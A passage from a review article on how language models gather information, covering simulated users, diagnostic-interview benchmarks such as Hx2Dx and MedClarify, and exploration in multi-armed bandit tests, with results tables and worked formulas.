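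GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the look-alikes, a preference of only 5 to 11 percentage points. On 17 of the larger tasks, even that preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

Part of the shortfall may have little to do with priorities. An agent can't infer from a timetable that a particular flight has picked up a tailwind, and on a large task it has dozens of flights to ask about and at most 15 replies. But the agents had a solver, so they could have changed one deadline at a time, solved the problem again and asked about the deadlines that altered the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest building a questioner that works this way, but they have not tested one.

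Final plans were much better than first plans, but they are weak evidence of how well a model asks questions, because the agent also learns from a rejection that something is wrong and often which part of the plan failed. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 although it asked fewer than one question per task. Feedback helped mostly on smaller problems. On the same 17 larger tasks, every model's final loss was still between 0.77 and 0.82.

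### How people answer

To tune the simulated operator, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the role in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies said only that the plan was wrong or gave a hint, leaving out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model with the same notes left the fact out in 7% of such replies. The researchers found no factual errors when they checked the model's answers, so it would have passed as a substitute for people if they had tested only accuracy.

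The difference made it harder to get the first plan right with the ordinary simulated operator than with people, but easier to repair it. With the simulator, 48% of first plans and 6.1% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 33% and 7.6% with people. People disclosed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 against 1.24), which may have helped with the first plan.

The tuned operator left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to the human rate, and led to final plans about as good as those made with people. Tang and colleagues don't report this comparison for first plans, which the benchmark scores. In the human sessions, which covered 22 of the 24 smaller tasks, a third of DeepSeek's first plans failed. With the tuned operator, its first plan failed on 16 of the 24. The solver was different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the failure rates in the main test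 may well be higher than they would be with people. The basic finding still holds, because when people gave the planner every fact at the start, only 6% of first plans were infeasible.

### Simulated customers and patients

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulated users played customers on the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a widely used test of service agents. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. It had less to ask simulated customers because they typically opened with a name, email address, order number and date, where a person would write that they needed help with a return. People also sent far more short messages (29% of turns, against 1% for GPT-4o) and complained more when things went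 wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and prompting one simulator to behave more like a human made it less realistic overall.

These participants were themselves playing a role. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which uses real purchase outcomes, suggests that the gap also exists with real customers. It reports that simulated customers stayed interested in cases where the real ones lost interest.

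The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when one Claude model replaced another as the customer. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. Yet reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies in that test to be wrong. Simulated replies can each be plausible but, taken together, be more complete or more patient than real people's replies would be.

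Simulated users can also hide why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated ones. They traced 62% of the failures with human users to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Tests with simulated users therefore mostly reveal the agent's own errors, and less often its inability to handle a vague or mistaken customer. Agents succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less well for the second group.

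Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where agents succeeded with people 31% of the time. That result is weaker because they defined the hardest tasks as those the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and it would probably have succeeded on some of them in a sixth.

In medicine, simulated users gave almost no indication of where real ones would struggle. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through everyday medical scenarios, most of them with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while simulated patients using the same chatbots did so in 60.7%. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were no easier for people. In 16 of 30 conversations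 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots date from 2024, and a current one might ask for the missing symptoms, but testing it with simulated patients who mention them unprompted would not show whether it does.

Some evidence supports using simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, and gave each simulated user a profile of a real person's background and writing style. With these profiles, the simulated users' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Simulated users can therefore rank several assistants roughly correctly even if they overstate how well all of them do. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users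 for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

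## Diagnosing patients through questions and tests

A doctor begins a consultation with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the complaint. This list serves as the doctor's belief, which questions and tests can change. These questions and tests differ greatly in time, expense and risk, unlike the questions in a guessing game. Asking about alcohol takes a few seconds, while a brain scan can cost over a thousand dollars and a biopsy can injure the patient. The doctor must also decide when to stop investigating and name a disease.

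Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, put these considerations into one score. At each step, their agent takes the action a with the highest value of

EIG(a) − λ × c(a)

where EIG is the expected information gain, c(a) is the cost and λ sets how many bits a dollar is worth. Suppose a free question promises 0.3 bits and a $1,000 scan promises 0.6. If λ is 0.0005 bits per dollar, the scan scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the agent asks the question first. It gives a diagnosis once the most probable disease passes a set threshold, and gives none if the budget runs out before that.

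Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, consider one disease at a time and divide each test's expected information by the logarithm of its cost. Their agent stops testing when it expects no remaining test to move the disease's probability far enough towards 50%, where the verdict would change. This stopping rule is close to the value of information. But both methods apply the same threshold to every disease, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a pulled muscle. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also lets the model defer the decision.

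### Exam questions and the guessing problem

In a medical exam question, someone has already taken the history, chosen the tests and left out most of what was irrelevant, so the model only has to reach the conclusion. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned such questions into interviews by showing the model only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The model could then question a simulated patient, which had the rest of the record, or pick one of the multiple-choice answers.

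In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and no energy. The model must choose between diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. According to the full record, she also feels hopeless, has lost weight and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all now old. When they could ask questions, they usually asked none, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower than when they had to answer immediately. They also had trouble using the information from their own interviews. When Li and colleagues deleted repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to slightly more than it had been without questions. The best method made the model explain and rate its confidence before each decision to ask or answer, which closed about half the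 gap to the accuracy reached with the full record.

MediQ's opening and four options often contain enough information for a good guess, a weakness that became more serious as models improved. Qwen3-30B was right in 58–69% of cases without asking anything, where random choice would give 25%. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* repeated each question four times, and the model chose correctly at least twice in 61–74% of cases, so luck on a single attempt does not explain its accuracy. Giving it the full record raised accuracy by only another 22 to 28 points. A respectable MediQ score therefore shows little about a model's ability to interview. As late as August 2026, *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* used the four-option format to test planning in diagnostic interviews.

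Most later designs make the model name the disease in its own words. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B on a selection of MediQ's diagnostic cases. The model was right in 26% of cases from the opening alone and in 50% from the complete case. In cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), with the pictures left out, the figures were 9% and 37%. The format doesn't account for the whole difference from Qwen3-30B's results, because the model was different and the set of cases was narrower. MT-InfoSeek, the test suite with the clinical decision trees, instead pairs the same opening with several possible answers.

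### Hx2Dx Arena: a thousand cases told in two ways

Hx2Dx Arena (Ravenda and colleagues, November 2026), which compares diagnosis from complete records with diagnosis from interviews, also requires a free-text diagnosis. Its 1,000 cases come from *NEJM* reports published between 1992 and 2026. The researchers left out patients who couldn't speak for themselves, such as those in a coma. They divided each report into a script for the patient, a list of every examination and test result, and the final diagnosis, and gave each part to a separate agent.

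The model under test plays the doctor and has up to 50 turns to ask questions and request tests. The patient answers briefly, in everyday language, and volunteers nothing. The model receives test results as the hospital recorded them, including the original X-rays and scans. The complete record consists of the script and the whole register, so both conditions use the same evidence.

A diagnosis counts as correct in the main results if it identifies the right kind of disease or mechanism, even if it isn't specific enough. The table also gives the stricter score.

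| Model | Complete record | Own interview | Own interview, exact diagnosis only | GLM's interview | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 36.6% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 32.7% | 54.1% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 7.7% | 48.0% | 71% |
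| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 6.3% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 44.9% | 65% |

The last two columns come from an experiment on where the loss arises. GLM 5.3 Flash was the best interviewer, so Ravenda and colleagues took its transcripts, removed the diagnosis and had each of the other models finish the consultation as if it had asked the questions itself. All six improved, and the three weakest recovered about two thirds of what they had lost by interviewing, which suggests that they could have diagnosed many more patients if they had asked better questions. GPT-6 Luna did slightly better with GLM's transcripts than GLM itself did, though the difference was within the margin of error.

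However, the transcripts included GLM's written readings of the medical images as well as the raw evidence, so a model that reads X-rays badly also received some help with interpretation. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of the weaker models' loss comes from gathering evidence poorly.

The stronger models recovered only 15–38% of their loss. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the rest to evidence that GLM failed to obtain. That is plausible, because every model still scored 10 to 28 points lower than with the complete record. But that record is also better organised than a long conversation, and Li and colleagues had found in MediQ that the conversational form itself lowers accuracy. Giving the models only the facts GLM had found, arranged like the complete record, could separate the two explanations.

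Longer interviews did not reliably lead to more accurate diagnoses. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. For most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and involved about one more test, probably because harder cases take longer. GLM requested many more tests than any other model. Hx2Dx has no penalty for tests beyond the turns they use, so its ranking doesn't show which model would diagnose patients most economically.

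### Strong reasoning with weak gathering

A study from January 2026 measured the gathering directly. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, broke 1,000 cases into single facts, such as one symptom or one laboratory value, and counted how many of them a model uncovered in up to 16 turns. The information coverage rate is

facts uncovered / all relevant facts in the case

The cases ranged from ordinary complaints to rare diseases. Across ten models, the success rate averaged about 20 percentage points lower in interviews than when the models were given the full case.

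GPT-5 had the highest average success rate in interviews, at 57%, but uncovered only 44% of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, uncovered 50% of the facts but succeeded in only 22% of cases. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models diagnosed much better but uncovered hardly any more facts. Training on medical text didn't help models uncover facts either. Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly better than the original when given full cases (38% against 36%) but only about half as well in interviews (13% against 27%), where it uncovered far fewer facts.

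Coverage is an imperfect measure of good questioning because it counts every fact equally. A doctor who finds the decisive symptom early can stop asking questions before learning most of the facts in the patient's record, and GPT-5 may need fewer facts because it infers more from each. Still, successful interviews had higher coverage than failed ones on the two hardest sets of cases.

Long and colleagues also split the work between two models. One interviewed the patient, and the other proposed a diagnosis, checked whether the evidence supported it and sent back a list of what was missing. When Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the reasoning, the success rate was 58%, compared with 52% when GPT-5-mini did both. When GPT-5-mini asked and Qwen2.5-7B reasoned, the rate was 27%, almost the same as for Qwen2.5-7B alone, although the pair uncovered more facts. The extra facts therefore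 helped Qwen2.5-7B much less than GLM's transcripts helped the small models in Hx2Dx. Qwen2.5-7B had little to gain, since it diagnosed only 37% of patients even when given the full case.

### Paying for tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which uses 304 difficult *NEJM* cases and assigns a dollar cost to gathering information. A model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor asks for it specifically. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the doctor asks, and requesting tests ends the visit. Tests are priced at what a large American health system charged in 2023.

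The Gatekeeper invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, so the player could tell that the doctors had followed a different line of investigation. Hx2Dx returns only genuine findings, even though this leaves the clue in place. Invented results also carry risk, but physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as possible problems and none as giving away the diagnosis.

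Microsoft also built an orchestrator in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or make a diagnosis.

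| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels with o3, answers combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For o3, the orchestrator's main benefit was lower cost. With no budget limit, it cut spending by 40%, but its 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more in accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, it considered poisoning from the start and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering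 any tests. The patient admitted to drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

The comparison with physicians is much less informative than the gap suggests. The physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist, and they had to work without search engines, reference books or colleagues. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. The table scores them on only the 56 newest cases and the models on all 304, though the models tended to do better on those 56. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would find a disease that isn't there, a mistake that could lead to many needless tests in a general practice.

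The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, yet o3 was far more accurate than any model that conducted its own interviews in Hx2Dx. The scores aren't directly comparable because the cases and rules differ.

### Choosing questions by expected information

MedClarify chooses questions with a calculation instead of a panel. On each turn, a language model lists five candidate diseases with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions to distinguish the leading disease from each of the others, plus one to find diseases not on the list. For each question, the model revises its list for a hypothetical "yes" and a hypothetical "no". The harness asks the question with the best score, updates the probabilities and repeats the process for up to ten questions.

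Half of the score is the expected fall in entropy, but Wong and colleagues give "yes" and "no" equal weight even when one answer is very unlikely. With eight animals, this would give "Is it the penguin?" an expected fall of 3 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 2.81), or about 1.6 bits, when the correct figure is 0.54. The rest of the score is higher for questions whose two answers point to unrelated groups of diseases, and for questions that keep several diagnoses open.

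In one example, a 50-year-old man had had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. MedClarify without the calculation asked mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels and diagnosed a heart problem. The full system also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly identified an inflamed pancreas.

Across 469 cases, MedClarify cut the error rate by about a third, from 83.4% for a single guess based on the opening of the case to 56.5%. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 48%, which doesn't match its own results. Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, which raised accuracy by 21 points. Choosing questions by a calculated score added another 5.7. On the MediQ cases, the scoring added 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2.3 for GPT-5.1.

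MedClarify diagnosed 43.5% of cases correctly after asking at most ten questions, close to the 45.7% that the same model achieved when given complete cases. The interview was easier than in Hx2Dx because the simulated patient had the whole case file and could answer questions about laboratory results and scans.

### When the patient is a real person

The patients in all these benchmarks are language models working from a case file, which could bias the results in either direction. The patient in Hx2Dx volunteers nothing, but a real patient might mention the decisive symptom unprompted. Real patients also give vague or contradictory answers, and Wong and colleagues expect MedClarify to do worse with them than in simulation.

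The trial by Bean and colleagues, described in the previous section, found a large difference in that direction between members of the public and simulated patients. But the trial scored the person's final answer, so a chatbot could suggest the right condition and still fail if the person didn't adopt it. The same conversation would count as a success on the Hx2Dx and MedClarify benchmarks, which grade the model's own diagnosis.

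Ravenda and colleagues cite studies in which language models outperformed clinicians at diagnostic reasoning but did not significantly improve physicians' performance when the physicians used them as an aid.

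## Exploring or exploiting: bandit problems

In a diagnostic interview, the doctor gathers evidence before acting on it, but many decisions don't allow this separation. A clinic with two treatments for the same condition can learn which works better only by giving them to patients, and some patients will get the worse one. The clinic exploits when it gives the treatment that has done better so far, and explores when it gives the other one to learn more about it.

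The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of the choice between exploring and exploiting. Its name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm a gives a random reward with a fixed mean μ(a), which the agent doesn't know. The agent's choices never change the arms, so when planning ahead it only has to consider how each choice affects what it will know later.

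Cumulative regret adds up what the agent loses by not always choosing the best arm:

R(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(a_t)], summed over rounds 1 to T

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm and a_t is the arm chosen in round t. Because the formula uses true averages, a lucky payout doesn't lower the regret. If one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.5, each choice of the second adds 0.1 to the regret. An agent stuck on the second arm for 50 rounds has a regret of 5, which keeps growing at the same rate until it switches.

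### Two rules that explore

The greedy rule tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. Suppose one arm pays out 60% of the time and four others 40%. The best arm fails on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others succeeds on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. When both happen, the rule never picks the best arm again, because that arm's average stays at zero while the average of any arm that has succeeded stays above zero. This alone causes the rule to fail in 0.4 × 0.87, or 35%, of runs, however long they last.

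The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus for arms that the agent has rarely tried:

score(a) = average of a + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number that went to arm a. An untried arm has an unlimited bonus, so the rule starts by trying each arm once. Suppose that after 12 pulls arm A has an average of 0.6 from 10 pulls and arm B has 0.5 from 2. The scores are

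A: 0.6 + √(2 × 2.485 / 10) = 0.6 + 0.705 = 1.305

B: 0.5 + √(2 × 2.485 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.576 = 2.076

The greedy rule would choose A, but UCB chooses B because two pulls are too few to estimate B's true average well. UCB would return to A if B's next three pulls all failed, when B's score would be 1.24 and A's 1.34.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by chance instead. The agent draws one plausible payout rate for each arm from its current belief and picks the arm with the highest draw. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the version for arms that either pay or don't. After S successes and F failures, the belief about an arm is a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a curve over the possible payout rates that narrows as results come in. Arm A, with 6 successes in 10, has Beta(7, 5), and arm B, with 1 in 2, has Beta(2, 2). B's draw is higher with probability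 5/13, so the agent picks B about 38% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the agent picks inferior arms less and less often.

With K arms and T rounds, the regret of Thompson sampling grows at most in proportion to √(K T ln T). When the number of rounds rises 100-fold, from 100 to 10,000, this limit rises only about 14-fold, so the limit on average regret per round falls. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that the method picks a wrong arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other strategy with the same starting beliefs. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the proof. A language model that can write code could solve a plain bandit problem by implementing Thompson sampling in a few lines. Researchers use bandits to test whether a model explores when nobody has told it to use such a rule, because most real tasks don't include that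 instruction.

### GPT-4 and the neglected button

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the five arms described above, presented as coloured buttons, usually for 100 rounds. They used 32 prompt designs, varying the story, the wording of the goal, the form of the history, the form of the answer and whether the model reasoned first. GPT-4 explored adequately in only one set-up.

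Total reward was a poor way to detect the problem. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was higher than UCB's (0.63 against 0.55 on a rescaled measure). Yet in half of the runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. In the other runs it had found the best button early and stayed with it, which raised the median. The researchers therefore counted the runs in which a model stopped pressing the best button altogether. More rounds don't help in such a run, because the model no longer receives evidence about the button it has dropped. When they extended the basic test to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs failed in this way and reward fell well below UCB's.

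Some prompts led to the opposite problem, too little exploitation. When GPT-4 gave a probability for each button and a program picked a button at random using those probabilities, GPT-4 kept spreading its choices almost evenly and made little use of what it had learned.

In the set-up that worked, which included a summary of each button's results, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of 40 runs, each 200 rounds long. The rate was 12% when it saw the raw list of rounds instead, and 47% for the greedy rule. The working set-up still had a slightly lower median reward than the greedy rule. Exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later, and 200 rounds were too few for the gain to show in the median.

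Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that a small change in wording also helped models of that generation. Telling the model to maximise reward by "finding out" which arm was best, rather than by pulling the best arm, lowered regret. With this wording, GPT-4 did about as well as the standard rules when two arms' payout rates differed by 0.4 or more, but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

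### Reading the history correctly

A model that stops choosing the best arm may have explored too little, or it may have misread its own results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* and have since added newer models. To test exploitation, they gave models a finished history with the same number of results for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the history was long or the averages were close, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

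Some of GPT-4's apparent failure to explore was therefore probably a failure to calculate averages, which also partly explains why the summary helped. Such errors are an unlikely cause for the newer models.

Models still had trouble with harder versions. In a contextual bandit, the best arm depends on the situation, as the best film depends on the viewer, so an average for each arm is no longer enough. Harris and Slivkins gave the models two numbers that affected the reward from each of two buttons. The GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size but worse than linear regression, a standard method that fits a straight-line relationship. That comparison favours regression, because the rewards did follow straight lines. But in a text-based task where they didn't, regression still picked the best action about 70% of the time, more often than any language-model set-up.

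Code helped with the numerical task, where GPT-4 with a Python interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without one. Only models in the GPT-4 family had the interpreter, so the result doesn't show how well a newer model would do if it could run the regression itself.

### Greed, copying and knowing without doing

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked more closely at why models explore too little. They tested the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open 2024 model family, and gave each model 50 rounds.

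With ten buttons and step-by-step reasoning, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average and the smallest tried 4. Without reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds and kept pressing the best one they had found. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45% of them.

This is not always a mistake in such a short test. With 20 buttons, UCB must spend its first 20 rounds trying each button once, and the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short run. The ten-button test is better evidence of a fault, since 50 rounds leave enough time to use what a model learns by exploring.

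The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent action in its history. The researchers wrote histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times and asked the models for the next action. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the largest model did so 14% of the time. Training on text may cause this tendency, since predicting text often means continuing a pattern.

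A third test examined what Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They told the largest model to write out the UCB rule, compute every button's score and then act on the result. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases, but when it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Because these two choices can differ only while some buttons remain untried, the gap consists largely of cases in which the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed one it had already tried. This resembles the choice loss that Sun and colleagues measured in GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

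When the researchers made the largest model try every button once at the start, its regret fell almost to that of UCB. This also supports the view that exploration was the missing step, because the model chose well once it had some evidence about each option.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote a short piece of reasoning and chose a button, and training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs more likely. The payoffs varied between bandits, so the models couldn't memorise a good button.

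Regret fell for both models. The smallest model's coverage of ten buttons was lower after 10,000 training updates, but after 30,000 it was 12 percentage points above its starting level. The model also copied the most frequent action in the history less often. When an action appeared at most ten times, the share of choices that went to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, but this share stayed high when an action was repeated many times.

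Training on ordinary payoffs encourages exploration only indirectly, since trying a new button often yields less reward than pressing a known good one. Adding one point of reward during training for each untried button the model pressed raised coverage to 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary training. A model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained model that used it. Training on examples from UCB brought regret close to UCB's own.

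Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model explore more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which let agents roam text-based environments without a task, reports that training on task success can impair exploration. A reward for finishing a task favours the quickest known route, while exploring may help only in later tasks. The choice of reward probably matters more than the training method.

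### Names that mislead

UCB uses only numbers, but a language model also reads the options' names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much these names matter. Their three options had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main experiment, each option gave the same reward every time, so trying each once was enough to find the best.

The researchers named the options with random strings, words with a pleasant or unpleasant tone, the ranks "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". In the helpful version the best option had the best name, and in the misleading version they swapped the names of the best and worst options. The table gives regret for a task about recommending clothes, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. In this task the descriptions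 were clothes that a model could match to the user and climate in the prompt.

| Agent | Random names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

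Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB when the options had random names. OLMo chose the worst option in every round of every run when it was called "Highest". Gemini mostly resisted misleading names, except when it had to match clothes to a user. In a version about choosing fields to farm, Gemini's regret stayed at 0.15 with misleading descriptions, while OLMo's rose to 0.97.

Names usually carry information, and an ideal agent would start with a belief that reflects it. Austin and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any influence of names as a departure from rational behaviour. Using this information is how Qwen3 and OLMo achieved near-zero regret with helpful names, which UCB cannot do. The mistake is to treat the name as certain when two more tries would have checked it. Over a long task, those tries add little regret compared with choosing the worst option throughout.

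The models also explored much more when payoffs were negative, except where they already tried every option. The researchers lowered every payoff by 100, so that the options paid −25, −50 and −75. This kept the differences between the options the same, so it would not change how an ideal agent behaves. The models seem to have treated a positive payoff as good enough and a negative one as a reason to look elsewhere, even though they had no evidence about what the other options paid.

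A warning that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both usually lowered regret when the names were misleading but raised it when they were helpful, so neither works in all cases. The effects varied widely in size, and each condition had only ten runs.

The same sensitivity to names is useful when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick 10 candidates from 1,682 films for a particular user. UCB, a standard rule, then chose among those candidates for 1,000 rounds. It earned 672 points with Qwen-2.5's candidates and 735 with Mistral-7B's, compared with 570 for films picked at random. GPT-4o similarly proposed good titles for scientific papers from their abstracts. Harris and Slivkins describe this as exploration, but using prior knowledge to shorten a list is a different skill from deciding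 when to retry a neglected option, which was left to UCB in the film experiment.

### Gathering evidence and using it

In an ordinary bandit, every choice both earns a reward and provides evidence, so it can be hard to tell why an agent chose badly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward from the evidence-gathering stage. A player faces four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one, and only that answer counts. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, which shows what the player does when a favourite is blocked.

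Each press multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by a fixed factor for each color. Red is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, and green is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Every button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the first press of button A gives red, A's chance rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 3), or 37.5%. A second red raises it to 52%, but a green after that lowers it to 18%.

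The best strategy is to press the available button most likely to be the biased one, and to name the most likely button at the end. Gathering evidence well here means testing the leading candidate, whereas in a bandit problem it often means returning to an arm that has been tried less. An ideal player wins only 67.8% of games, because some games are very short and blocked buttons limit the tests.

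Of the 50 people recruited for a live competition, 46 completed 100 games each. They won about 61% of their games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. Each model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

To find out where players lost games, Guiomar and colleagues took the evidence that each player had gathered and computed how often an ideal final answer would have won. This divides the shortfall into two parts:

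sampling loss = ideal success rate − success rate with the player's evidence and an ideal final answer

inference loss = success rate with the player's evidence and an ideal final answer − player's success rate

| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People chose their tests almost perfectly but made mistakes when they combined the results. Several models with extended reasoning matched or outperformed people at drawing the conclusion, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of tests. This difference was statistically significant in all but one model condition.

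In eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. For example, in 15-round games, GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. The button it tested had about a 25% chance of being the biased one, no better than a random pick, and the button it finally named had a 52% chance. With extended reasoning, the chance rose to 61% for the last buttons it tested and 80% for its final answer.

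The comparison between 10.9 and 3.0 points exaggerates the contrast, because players in this game lose fewer points through poor tests than through poor conclusions. When the researchers weakened the link between a simulated, nearly ideal player's beliefs and its tests, the player lost 7 points. It lost 39 when they weakened the link between its beliefs and its final answer. Proportions give a fairer comparison. The average figures imply that reasoning removed about 37% of the sampling loss and 79% of the inference loss, which is still a gap, but a smaller one.

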